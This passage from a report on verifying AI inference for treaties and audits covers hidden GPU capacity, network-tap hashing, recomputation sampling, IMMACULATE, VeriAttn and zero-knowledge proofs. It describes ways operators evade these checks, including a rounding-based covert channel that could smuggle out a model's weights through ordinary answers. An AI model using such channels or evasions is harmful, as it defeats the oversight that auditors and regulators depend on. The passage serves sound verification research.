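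An operator can run a model outside the attested machine without extra hardware. Gloria Z points out that after an auditor has verified one confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can start a second one that runs a different model or skips all monitoring. TEEs are isolated from each other as well as from the operator, so the approved logger can't detect the second machine. The operator could also use undeclared chips, in the same building or elsewhere.

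### What a hidden one percent can do

Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1 percent of this capacity, it has 100 GPUs' worth, or 10¹⁷ operations per second. Gloria Z calculates how long the hidden capacity would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The answer is 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to about 100. Real workloads rarely run at a chip's full speed, and at 40 percent of it the operator would need about 290 days.

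The hidden GPUs could also answer prompts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100-generation GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 100 of them could generate about 17 million 1,000-token answers per day, and none would appear in the log.

A treaty inspector can't accept a gap of this size. A court that wants every request a user made has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one unlogged answer uses half a second of one GPU's capacity. But a user who only wants to check a single exchange can ignore Premise 9. If the other premises about that exchange hold, the model processed "Greet me", regardless of what other machines were doing.

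### Accounting for the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors must account for the use of known data centers and make sure nobody has a secret one.

In a known data center, verifiers can compare the declared work with the capacity. At 2,000 tokens per second each, 10,000 GPUs can produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If the log records only 1.2 trillion, about 30 percent of the capacity was either idle or used for something else. Power meters can help distinguish the two, because busy GPUs draw more power. Gloria Z adds that training and answering prompts leave different patterns in power use and network traffic. But an estimate that is off by 2 percent can't reveal hidden work that uses 1 percent of the capacity. The operator could also hide the gap by adding invented work to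 the log.

Inspectors could test a GPU by requesting a quick calculation that uses the model weights it supposedly holds. If the GPU has to fetch the weights from elsewhere, its answer arrives late. The chip's performance counters would give more detail, but the CounterSEVeillance attack showed that such counters can leak secrets from protected machines.

Another possibility is to make every GPU in the building attest that it runs approved software, which would leave no GPU free for a second virtual machine. This requires a full list of the chips, and an operator who has stolen an attestation key could forge the missing attestations. Gloria Z says there is "no settled design" for putting a tight limit on unknown computing.

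Devices inside a declared data center cannot reveal secret data centers. To find those, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. States could set up these methods with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months. The 100 hidden GPUs fall well below that scale, and a single extra prompt is far too small for any of these methods to detect.

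### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues would monitor the cables instead of the chips. Their design works as follows:

1. A gateway removes the encryption from incoming traffic and passes it through a monitoring device on the way to the servers. Answers take the same route back.
2. The device overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry a message either.
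3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A splitter, an optical component with no electronics, gives the operator a copy of the outgoing light. The operator checks that only correct hashes have left.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator has to supply the original data to a secure facility for checking.

Step 2 needs random numbers that neither side controls, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

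The hashes cover a request as it crossed the boundary. They don't cover the token list, because the servers inside apply the template and the tokenizer. But they make it much harder to leave out a whole exchange. The payroll program had to leave the building to reach the user, so if the device covered every cable, it would have hashed the sixth attempt and its answer even if a machine without a logger had handled them.

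A run whose prompt and answer both stay inside produces no such traffic. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device prevents the export of results from secret work but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. The device also does little to stop hidden messages in incoming prompts, and it relies on guards and inspections to rule out concealed radios or signals sent through the power lines.

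If traffic is still encrypted inside the data center, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator has to store the keys. In a private service where the operator isn't supposed to have those keys, the TEE would have to keep them for a later audit.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Most of this would be formatting, because each token can be wrapped in about 200 bytes of it. Hard drives to store this data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete design is still untested.

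### Running the prompt again

To test whether a hashed record is true, the verifier can have the model process the recorded prompt again and compare the answers. Repeating everything would take a second data center, so the verifier picks records at random. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, then k checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

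If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 random checks will find at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. This chance is the same for a million records as for a trillion. As with sampling a log, the method can reveal widespread falsification but will probably miss a single false record.

Recomputing the answer from the recorded prompt can expose a hidden instruction. If the operator secretly told the model to refuse every question about security, the recorded prompt would probably produce a different answer without that instruction. A match shows only that the recorded prompt could have led to the answer, and other prompts may fit too. For example, if the operator swapped the user's request for a cruder one and the model replied "I can't help with that," the recorded request might well produce the same sentence. Fewer prompts fit a long answer, and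 a record of the scores the model gave to possible tokens would also narrow the possibilities.

Rounding causes a further problem because it can make a result depend on the order of the calculation. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles 32 requests at once instead of eight. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token may then change.

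Rounding can therefore make an honest operator fail the test, which gives a dishonest one an excuse for failing. If the verifier tolerates small deviations, the operator can use them to hide messages. Based on earlier research, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way, even when the rerun uses the same random seed. A 10-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so an operator could spread it over 800,000 tokens of harmless-looking answers, which one GPU can generate in under seven minutes. With 200,000 GPUs at full load, the leak would reach 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

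The best remedy is to make the calculation repeatable. Many serving programs already give identical results when the hardware, low-level software and batch size are the same. DeepSeek has also released software whose results don't depend on the batch. If an auditor plans to rerun prompts, the log should therefore also record the chip type, software version and batch.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to limit how much unexplained information an operator can send out. The operator has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. A token that the calculation gave a 50 percent chance leaves one bit unexplained, and a token with a 99 percent chance leaves about 0.0145 bits. The smaller the total of unexplained bits, the less room the operator has to send out the results of undeclared work.

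### Checking the calculation

*IMMACULATE* allows for rounding differences by comparing scores instead of answers. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, and the provider returns each answer with a commitment to the scores behind every token. These scores take up about a kilobyte per token. The auditor then identifies themselves and demands a proof, which the provider produces by recalculating the scores at higher precision. The recalculation follows the tokens the model originally chose, so a near-tie between two tokens doesn't make the later scores impossible to compare.

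Substituting a smaller model produces much larger differences than rounding does in honest runs. In tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the difference exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 0.017 percent of tokens in honest runs and 11 percent when an eight-billion-parameter version was secretly substituted. Lower-precision arithmetic was harder to detect, and checks caught only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of the requests that used it. But if a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and checks catch 1 percent of those, each check has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting cheating, and about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance. The scheme reduced the server's throughput by at most 1 percent.

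Text secretly added to a prompt should also shift the scores. However, *IMMACULATE* assumes a provider who cheats on at least a tenth of requests to save money, and a longer prompt costs the provider more. The auditor also tests only their own questions, so they learn nothing about any other customer's prompt. The scheme is meant to avoid trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel TDX machine, where each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. A cryptographic proof could replace the TEE but would require more computation.

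*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, a system that keeps the TEE but doesn't trust the GPU. It extends Slalom's random test to language models, in particular to attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. The TEE accepts results within a small tolerance to allow for rounding. If an error is ten times the tolerance, one check misses it about 8 percent of the time, and five independent checks all miss it about three times in a million.

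Attention also involves exponentials, which this test can't handle. VeriAttn checks them using the rule that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the GPU should return e¹ and e². The TEE picks the weights 3 and 5, computes the logarithm of (e¹)³ × (e²)⁵, and compares it with 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. Because the weights are secret, it would be hard for the GPU to return false results that also give 13.

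Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a TDX machine with an ordinary GPU connection. For a 6,000-token prompt, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than with the older approach. This helps data centers where only the logger fits in the TEE, because the TEE can now confirm that an unprotected GPU processed the recorded tokens. The verifier still has to trust the TEE, and the paper's threat model excludes side channels.

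With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier wouldn't have to trust any chip. The operator would prove that a model with a published hash turned a certain input into a certain output, without revealing the model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, one such system, zkLLM, took about 100 times as long as VeriAttn. Proofs like these may be practical for a small sample of requests, but not for every request.

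| Method | What it can show about prompts | What the verifier relies on | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | How much unlogged work is possible | Meters and a full list of chips | Sensors and inspections | Small amounts of hidden work |
| Network taps | Which requests and answers crossed the boundary | Its own hashing device, splitters and guards | Storage under 1 percent of the data center's cost | Token lists and runs that stay inside |
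| Recomputation | Whether the recorded prompt could have produced the answer | The computer that repeats the run | A few thousand reruns per audit | Rounding and rare false records |
| *IMMACULATE* | Whether the provider ran the promised model on the auditor's questions | A TEE or a cryptographic proof | At most 1 percent of throughput, plus slow proofs | Occasional cheating and other customers' prompts |
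| VeriAttn | Whether the GPU worked on the tokens in the TEE | The processor's TEE | Faster than older checks of this kind | Runs on other machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a committed model turns the recorded input into the output | Mathematics | About 100 times slower than VeriAttn | Runs that nobody submits for proof |

### Does verification need a chip that both sides trust?

Gloria Z favors building on commercial TEEs because they are practical. Companies already sell private AI services whose software checks an attestation quote for every user, so regulators could add logging and compute accounting to a system that customers already pay for. Gloria Z thinks the known attacks are numerous but fixable, and considers the vendors' control of the signing keys the biggest open question. Chip designs that anyone can inspect would help in the long run.

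*IMMACULATE* objects that trusted execution environments are expensive to adopt. Only certain NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode, so providers that use Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips would have to redesign their systems. This objection may weaken, since Google already mentions protected versions of its own chips in its plans for private AI.

Cankaya and colleagues object that a state could tamper with a chip through a design component bought from another company, through tiny changes in the silicon's chemistry, or by swapping the silicon inside the package. No software update can repair any of these. In their design, each side relies only on its own processors and on simple optical parts that both can inspect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise has each side supply its own computer for recomputation, and the sides then compare the results.

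This argument is convincing for two hostile states, since either could suspect the other of having influenced a chip maker. But it moves much of the burden to physical security, because both sides still have to be sure that the device covers every cable and that no other data center exists. A domestic regulator dealing with an ordinary company has less reason to fear sabotaged chips, and can ask for TEEs that are already on the market.

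Baker and colleagues would combine chip features with network taps, so that a cheater would have to get past both. They think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while inspectors could add some kinds of network tap to existing hardware. They warn that states could probably still evade either one until research has advanced considerably. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the timeline, suggesting that verification in data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Its approach would combine special-purpose hardware in each data center with a shared facility, verified by both sides, that can analyze confidential data.

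The most systematic comparison, *Beyond Training* (September 2026), rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis. It rates TEE-attested model runs as near-term, but estimates that zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-signed certificates for each output need five to ten years of research. These estimates draw on four large vendors, so they leave out smaller companies such as Phala, which already issues signed receipts.

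*Beyond Training* also rates each method against 12 kinds of opponent. TEE attestation is adequate against a moderately capable company that runs a model. Seventeen of the 20 methods are inadequate against a state that runs one, and the other three offer only partial protection: TEE attestation, signed records of a model's tool calls, and limits on how many requests a customer can make. A state can run models on its own servers, outside the platforms that apply most of these methods, and it may be able to compromise a chip vendor's keys.

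The ratings against opponents are largely one researcher's judgment. A second person rechecked seven of the 20 methods, but only for how soon they could be ready. Most of the methods are ones that model companies and cloud platforms can apply themselves, and the list includes neither network taps nor recomputation by an inspector. The ratings are a good reason not to rely on TEEs alone between rival states, but they don't show whether network taps and recomputation would do better.
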